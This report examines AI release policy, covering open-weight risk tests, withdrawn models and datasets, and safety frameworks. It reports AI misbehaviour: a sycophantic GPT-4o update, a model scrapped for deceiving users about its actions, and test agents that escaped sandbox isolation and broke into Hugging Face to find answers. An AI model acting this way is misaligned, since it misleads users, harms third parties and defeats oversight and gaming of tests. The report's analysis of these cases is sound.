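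People also measure danger differently. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese AI in absolute terms, by what the systems can do and not just by how far they trail American ones. Others look only at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. An open model that gives accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens is alarming by the absolute standard, but it may not matter by the marginal one if the same information is already on the internet.

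### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the marginal standard into a test with six steps, borrowing from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. Their 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. The test examines one kind of misuse at a time:

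1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters, for instance, catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the answers so far. The comparison can be with present conditions or with a hosted version of the same model, whose own safeguards may be weak.
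5. Ask how easily society could strengthen its defences, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite results.

| | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
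| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Removal of images by online platforms |
| Evidence of added harm | No known successful misuse of open models | Many real incidents, and much easier for non-experts |
| Ease of further defence | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone |
| Marginal risk in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

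Kapoor and colleagues did not recommend restricting the general models used to make fake images, even though the result for those images was clear. They thought it was generally impossible to stop these models from spreading, because many run on a phone or laptop, and recommended acting against models tailored to make such images instead. By the time the evidence was good enough to pass the test, it was too late to withhold the weights.

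Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence for the fourth step. They considered these studies insufficient on their own to show that open models add to the danger, but did not call them wrong.

The test has acknowledged limits. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't be the only basis for a release decision, and it covers only dangers that people have already thought of. Its results also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws, for example, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly favour attackers.

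Developers have been slow to adopt the approach. In November 2026, 33 months later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. They added that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm a model will do later, because users may fine-tune it or find new ways around its safeguards. They want developers to decide in advance which changes will require a new evaluation.

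### The NTIA report of July 2024

The US government had to apply the marginal standard almost immediately. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out. The agency received 332 public comments and published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1.

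NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. In practice, developers could go on publishing weights, and the government would watch for signs of danger. NTIA recommended three kinds of work:

- **Collecting evidence.** The government should support research on risks, encourage audits and disclosure (and compel them if appropriate), and develop indicators and thresholds.
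- **Evaluating it.** Officials should measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones, and the government should keep enough experts to interpret the results.
- **Acting on it.** If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures.

NTIA left the thresholds to later work, so developers could not tell what result would lead to a restriction. It also acknowledged that its standard was difficult to meet, writing that even with a perfect forecast of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). When a standard is this hard to meet, the result depends mostly on the default, which in 2024 was that developers could publish weights freely.

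### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

NTIA also conceded the main argument for earlier restrictions. It wrote that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. That delay would be damaging but correctable for a hosted model, whereas a restriction on an open-weight model would come too late because nobody can recall the copies.

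Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave society unprotected. The dilemma is harder for open weights because weights released while a government waits may be impossible to recall. A government can repeal an unnecessary restriction, but it cannot restore the research and business lost in the meantime.

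*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems. It proposed staged release and gated access as ways to keep many of the benefits of openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that its discussion of cyberattacks, like those in other studies, lacked evidence of added harm. But the recommendation mainly concerns models more capable than those of 2023, and misuse of a model can't be documented before the model exists. The proposed alternatives also have a practical weakness, since gated models can leak, as LLaMA did within a week of its release by Meta.

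Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), object to requiring proof before regulating. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to study, so this requirement rewards companies that don't look for it. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document models, assess their risks and report incidents. NTIA recommended something similar, but would mostly have encouraged disclosure and compelled it only where appropriate.

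Toh and Jain would reverse the burden of proof. They propose that an independent body assign each system a level of access. If nobody has yet shown that a system is safe, the body could provisionally place it in a stricter level until the developer supplies the evidence. Under the NTIA report, the same lack of evidence left weights freely available. Toh and Jain also doubt that a developer can ever supply enough evidence for a highly capable open-weight model. The developer tests the model it publishes, but users then fine-tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the results.

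Opponents answer that restrictions do harm immediately. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone, and that scientists need weights for several kinds of research. If only closed models existed, a few companies would also decide for everybody what model behaviour is acceptable. Some opponents distrust the motives behind the warnings. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts the observation that developers became secretive just as their models became commercially valuable. That is a reason to check a company's warning, but it doesn't make the warning false, and many supporters of restrictions sell no models.

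Björkegren also mentions a poll of AI experts on whether to ban future open models that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction. The experts were split, even though the dangerous ability was a premise of the question. More evidence about what models can do would therefore probably not have settled their disagreement.

### Whom withholding delays

Both sides make assumptions about who would gain access to a model and when. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) puts these assumptions into a mathematical model with three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign model. Defenders, including the people who maintain open-source software, often lack these options. Opportunists misuse whatever they can easily get.

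Suppose a developer withholds a model, and a group finds adequate substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year. The probability that the group has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). Release raises this probability to 1 at once, so the access it adds is

1 − (1 − e^(−λt)) = e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled adversaries, who would wait 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who would wait 1.43 years. They give these results after one year:

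| Group | Rate per year | Chance of access if withheld | Access added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

Withholding the model therefore holds back defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. But opportunists gain the most from release, so the table does not show that release is better. If access does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in skilled adversaries' hands, release has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 before counting opportunists. Opportunists' access rises by almost 1, so that benefit disappears if access does more than about 11% as much harm in their hands as in skilled adversaries' hands. A full comparison would also subtract the harm from being unable to recall the weights and add benefits such as privacy and competition.

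Different rates can reverse even the first result. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, in which case adversaries would gain more from equal access.

Commey assumes that skilled adversaries can remove a model's refusals, but that refusals still deter some casual misusers. Safety training may therefore be worth having even if a specialist can undo it by fine-tuning the model for a few dollars. This protection weakens once someone publishes a copy with the refusals removed, as happened to Llama 3 within 20 days.

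Commey compares four policies: permanent control by the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. With illustrative values, early access for defenders does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. The optimal head start is 1.72 years, but the model allowed at most two years, so the figure is not a recommendation. A head start helps only if defenders finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders install protection at a rate of 0.5 per year and adversaries find substitutes at 4 per year, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time.

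Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of values, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for permanent control rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges of the values and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them. Nobody has measured the rates, the harm done by opportunists or the speed at which defenders install protection. Isolated cases, such as Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion after hosted models refused, cannot supply these measurements. The calculation is most useful for identifying what a developer should find out before claiming that secrecy gains time or that release helps defenders.

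### The gap between open and closed models

In July 2026, two years after NTIA recommended measuring how far open models trail closed ones, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of that gap for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

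AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The attack on one network required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
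| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

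AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. They also lacked active defenders, so success there does not mean success against a well-protected company. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for general performance, based on outside data.

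A smaller gap strengthens the argument that withholding one model achieves little. As a rough illustration, suppose every group waits six months on average for a comparable open model, a rate of 2 a year. Releasing the withheld model today would then raise the chance of access after one year by only e^(−2), or about 0.14. This applies to opportunists too, because they can download the substitute as easily as anyone. (Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a particular group needs to put a substitute to use. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3.)

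But the argument works only if other developers keep publishing, because together they make the ability available to everyone. A rule that bound all the leading developers would make that take longer, while a rule for one company or country might make little difference.

For supporters of restriction, a smaller gap between closed and open models means less time to gather evidence. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Governments have the same few months to decide what to do. The NTIA study took nine months from the president's order to publication, so a government that began such a study when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would probably finish after an open model had caught up. To act in time, it would need to set its thresholds beforehand.

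The number of months is also a poor measure of how much models improve in that time. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them.

### What governments have done since 2024

The US has mostly promoted open weights since the NTIA report. Commey writes that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported them. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 a year later, the White House and Congress discussed proposals to ban or severely limit such models, despite strong opposition from Silicon Valley.

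The White House then chose a much milder policy. On 4 August 2026 it showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, said the plan covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities leapt. The exemption makes sense if open models are too far behind to be dangerous, but it is harder to defend on grounds of reversibility, because it exempts the releases that a developer cannot correct after a bad result.

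Congress also favoured promoting open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on their seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as leading American systems.

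The report's most important safety claim concerns a model from Z.AI, which it calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu. The report says an American developer found in September that the company's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. This appears to describe Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, which would mean the finding comes from a competitor of Z.AI. But NIST, the US standards agency, also rated the model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The committees concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

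Five months is within AISI's range, so this is not evidence that the gap had suddenly collapsed. But the gap now covers an ability that had led one company to withhold a model. Within half a year, anyone could download a model with that ability, as supporters of early restriction had predicted.

The committees also describe actual harm. In September and October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an openly available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence than any benchmark score, but it is still incomplete by the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, because it does not establish whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or older tools.

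The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing them systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures mainly address the models' origin and the danger of depending on China. A ban on contractors' use would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, and an equally capable American open-weight model would carry the same risk of misuse. The administration was considering an even weaker measure, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models but not restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

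By late November 2026, 28 months after the NTIA report, the US had not restricted the publication of weights. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so an open model can lose the exemption without evidence about the harm that particular model does.

No Western government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained, though US controls on chip exports may slow the training of later ones. China's rules cover AI services offered to the public at home and, as Commey notes, give the Chinese government no power over copies abroad. The government could still stop new releases. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and they discuss this as a commercial danger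 to American companies that have come to rely on those models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. If so, the gap could widen again without any new Western rule.

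## Models and datasets withdrawn after release

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer that still controls access to a model can withdraw it within days of learning about a fault. Meta withdrew its public demonstration of Galactica this quickly in November 2022, as did OpenAI with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The non-profit group LAION withdrew a dataset just as quickly in December 2023, but other people already had copies. In all three cases, a model or dataset with the same fault stayed in use.

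### Galactica

Meta introduced Galactica on 15 November 2022 as a language model for scientists. The paper, *Galactica* (2022), contrasts the model's curated collection of scientific texts with the unfiltered web pages used to train other models. It reports that the largest version scored 20.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 8.8% for Google's PaLM, a model more than four times as large. On the day of the release, Yann LeCun wrote on Twitter that Galactica would turn a typed text into a paper with relevant references and formulas.

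Users of Meta's Galactica demo got the invented citations and the praise for eating crushed glass that later made Meta cautious with LLaMA. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, described the output as "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Curated training data had not made the model reliable. Specialists already knew of this weakness, and the demo let anyone see it. An MIT Technology Review article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, pointed to a large body of research showing that language models assert falsehoods as facts.

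On 17 November the project's Twitter account thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now", without giving a reason. LeCun wrote more bluntly that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" (quoted in Hasnain, 2022). The demo was withdrawn three days after launch by most accounts, and two days after by some. Microsoft had been faster in 2016, when it shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to write racist posts.

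Accounts differ on whether the weights were still openly available. The announcement said that the models were available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) interpreted this to mean that researchers had to request them, but Snoswell and Burgess wrote twelve days later that anyone could still use the model. Their account fits better with Meta's original open release.

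Meta removed only the easiest way to use Galactica. This made sense if the main danger was that casual readers would mistake the model's text for science, because few of them would install a model themselves. It did not hinder anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers. The removal also stopped casual users from generating more embarrassing screenshots. Meta gave no official reason, so outsiders can't tell whether protecting readers or avoiding embarrassment mattered more.

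### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. LAION published the list without the images, and developers used the links to gather training data for image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, someone alerted Hugging Face in August 2022, long before the dataset was withdrawn, to an entry that seemed to concern paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, noticed this exchange, found another suspicious caption, and tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms.

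Thiel began searching the dataset for child sexual abuse material in September 2023, using several methods described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Two methods compared the images with known abuse images using hashes, short codes computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it finds only exact copies. PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, gives similar codes to images that look alike, so it can find resized copies. Thiel also searched for images that closely resembled known ones and used classifiers to pick out likely new cases, which outside parties then checked.

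The study confirmed 1,008 links to actual or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million entries. Press reports gave other totals, partly because some included unconfirmed cases. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), for example, mentions more than 3,000 suspected instances.

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's official publication date and 16 months after the August 2022 complaint. Its only known response to that complaint was to delete one link.

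LAION (2024) blamed Stanford for part of the delay, complaining that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg a day before its release, although Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months. The objection is reasonable because the links stayed public in the meantime. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, told OpenAI about the fine-tuning problem before publishing it.

The law probably explains much of the speed. In its statement on the day of the withdrawal, LAION (2023) mentioned a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner and acknowledged that European privacy law required such material to be deleted immediately. Unlike Meta with Galactica, LAION could not weigh the benefits of leaving the links up against the harm.

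### The cleaned dataset

LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, a little over eight months after the withdrawal. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied more than 16 million hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and Thiel supplied others. LAION compared them with hashes of the dataset's images that researchers had computed in early 2023, which let it remove 2,236 links without opening any of them.

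LAION called 2,236 links an upper bound, because many of them were probably dead. The bound applies only to material the organisations already knew about. Their lists would not include unreported abuse images, and LAION's exact matching would miss altered copies of known ones. LAION partly made up for this by also removing about 65 million entries that had suspicious words in their captions and that a classifier had rated very likely unsafe.

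Other people still had copies of the original dataset. LAION urged them to delete or clean those copies, but could not publish the 2,236 links because they would have served as a directory of abuse images. Instead, holders of an old copy could compare it with the new list and delete every entry missing from the new one. The missing entries also included tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison did not reveal which ones were illegal.

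LAION also required researchers to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading the new versions. This gave LAION some idea of who had the data, but LAION could not force anyone to stop using the old version.

### Why Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed available

Cleaning a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. Stanford had therefore recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and that distribution stop "where feasible", as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports. The main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images. Runway had created it with computing power paid for by Stability AI.

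Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, more than eight months after the recommendation to stop distributing it. The company controlled the page and could have deleted the model at any time, so control over access did not ensure a fast withdrawal.

The reason for the removal is disputed. Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) instead suggests that questions from its writers to Runway and Hugging Face prompted the removal. The model was then the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over six million downloads in a month, so lack of maintenance is a weak explanation for removing it that day. Press pressure fits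 the timing better, though the journalists' questions arose from the Stanford finding.

Copies remained for several reasons. The model had been downloadable since 2022, under a licence that let people pass it on. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself, and some copies stayed on its site. A notice in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one of them as a mirror of Runway's retired page. Another platform, Civitai, kept the model and hundreds of versions derived from it. It said it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

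It is also uncertain how much safer people would have been without these copies. The Stanford group thought that the abuse images probably made harmful output easier to produce, but did not compare Stable Diffusion with a version trained on clean data. Some offenders had also fine-tuned image generators on abuse images of their own, which they could do with a model not trained on LAION-5B.

### The GPT-4o update

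In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to reinforcement learning. The reward in this training combines several signals, such as correctness and safety, and for this update OpenAI added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

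OpenAI had a warning before the launch, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The chosen version, known internally as HH, did best in a trial with a small share of users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it felt off.

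OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. According to both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from its own experts and launched the update because the user data looked good. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although avoiding flattery was already one of its published rules for the model's behaviour.

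| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI sent the update to all users, who soon began to complain |
| 27 April | OpenAI decided to withdraw it and changed the model's hidden instructions that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring an earlier version |
| 29 April | Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would soon reach paying ones |
| 2 May | OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes |

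OpenAI completed the rollback about four days after the launch ended, for a product that 500 million people used each week. It described the restored version, the March update known as GG, as more balanced, but Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was still somewhat sycophantic, but it attracted less ridicule because it was less blatant than HH, the withdrawn update.

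This choice may have had serious consequences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many of the crises the model caused or which version was involved, and some began before the April update. They still suggest that withdrawing HH removed only part of the danger.

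### Whether OpenAI's new launch review lasted

OpenAI promised on 2 May to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known faults.

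OpenAI continued its work on sycophancy with GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Early measurements on real conversations are more persuasive, because a model trained on such scores may learn to do well on that kind of test. In the real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In October OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the model, and it still ran such tests for teenage users in September 2026.

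The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also merged the Model Behavior team of about 14 people into the larger group that trains finished models, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The merger could give the team more influence over training, or make it harder for the team to object to a launch.

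The promise to block a launch over behaviour is harder to check, because outsiders rarely hear of versions that failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes behavioural tests the model had to pass before staff could use it widely, but OpenAI introduced these mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Better evidence came the same month, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it deceived users about its actions, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The May 2025 list included deception, so OpenAI seems to have kept at least that part of the promise for 16 months.

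### Visibility, cost and norms

| Withdrawn item | Who found the fault | Could the public see it? | Time to withdrawal | What the owner gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica demonstration | Users | Yes, by trying it | 2 to 3 days | A free demonstration |
| LAION-5B | Outside researchers | Only through their report | None after publication; 16 months after the first complaint | Its main dataset for eight months |
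| Stable Diffusion 1.5 page | The same researchers | Only through their report | Over 8 months | The official page of an old free model |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's testers, then users | Yes, by chatting | About 4 days | An update only days old |

Developers acted within days when users could see the fault. The LAION case shows that a fault need not be visible to users to prompt quick action if the material is illegal and a newspaper is about to report it. Runway's slow removal shows that a published finding alone may not prompt quick action.

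None of these withdrawals cost the owner much income. OpenAI had a working earlier version, GG, to restore, and it did not take the more expensive step of withdrawing GG as well. These cases therefore do not show how quickly a developer would withdraw a profitable model that it could not replace.

Galactica influenced one later decision, Meta's choice to restrict access to LLaMA. Meta dropped that approach with Llama 2, eight months after closing the Galactica demonstration. Galactica did not make more thorough testing before public demonstrations the norm, since OpenAI still missed an obvious fault in 2025.

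The LAION finding came closer to changing a norm. In April 2024, four months after the Stanford report, ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to principles for keeping child abuse material out of AI development. Earlier reports of AI-generated abuse images had also created pressure for such a pledge. The pledge was voluntary, and Civitai, which also signed, was still offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 that August.

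OpenAI's new sycophancy tests changed only its own practice, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, about three years before the GPT-4o rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought sycophancy affected the whole industry and that solving it would take larger changes in how developers train their models.

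## Test results that delay, limit or stop a release

OpenAI's launch checks for its GPT-4o update did not test for flattery, so the company rolled the update back in April 2025 only after users complained. Developers try to make such decisions before release by using safety frameworks, which are published policies on which test results call for which safeguards or limits. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Both companies faced their hardest decisions under these policies in 2025 and 2026.

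### How a framework can save time

A developer that discovers an unexpected danger has to establish how serious it is, agree on a response and build the safeguards. The response lag is roughly the total time these steps take. A framework can shorten it because the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, sets the level at which it requires safeguards, and lists those safeguards. Staff who get a worrying test result then only have to decide whether the model has reached that level.

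OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against the lower level, High. OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

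Neither level forbids release, and the word "sufficiently" leaves room for judgment. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A framework also saves less time if the developer has described the safeguards but not built them.

### Anthropic's first use of ASL-3

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, the company trains a model to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires defences that can withstand sophisticated attackers, but not states.

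In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 for any model that reaches the threshold or that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the company's evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

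When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, one model before Claude Opus 4, it concluded that ASL-2 was enough but that a model in the near future might need more. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company then started to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, it decided to use them without first determining whether the model needed them, and it ruled out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2. It kept testing Opus 4 and reserved the right to remove the extra safeguards if the model did not need them.

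Some of the safeguards are classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related content in requests and answers. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the weights, including one that limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If, hypothetically, the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

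Anthropic thus treated uncertainty as a reason to act, unlike the NTIA, whose report on open weights had treated it as a reason to wait. The safeguards were ready on the day of the release, so there was almost no response lag. The only drawbacks for Anthropic were the computing power the safeguards used and the harmless questions they occasionally blocked. Anthropic still released the model to the general public through hosted access, so the case does not show whether it would give up a release over a test result.

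### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. To measure their full ability, it ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have. Each agent was a copy of a model working on a separate task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in search of answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

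| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an outage, made repairs and let the tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff connected it to the intrusion |
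| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

A framework cannot speed up a response if the warning does not reach the people who apply it. OpenAI responded within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, but almost eight weeks after the first sightings inside the company, because the people who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen.

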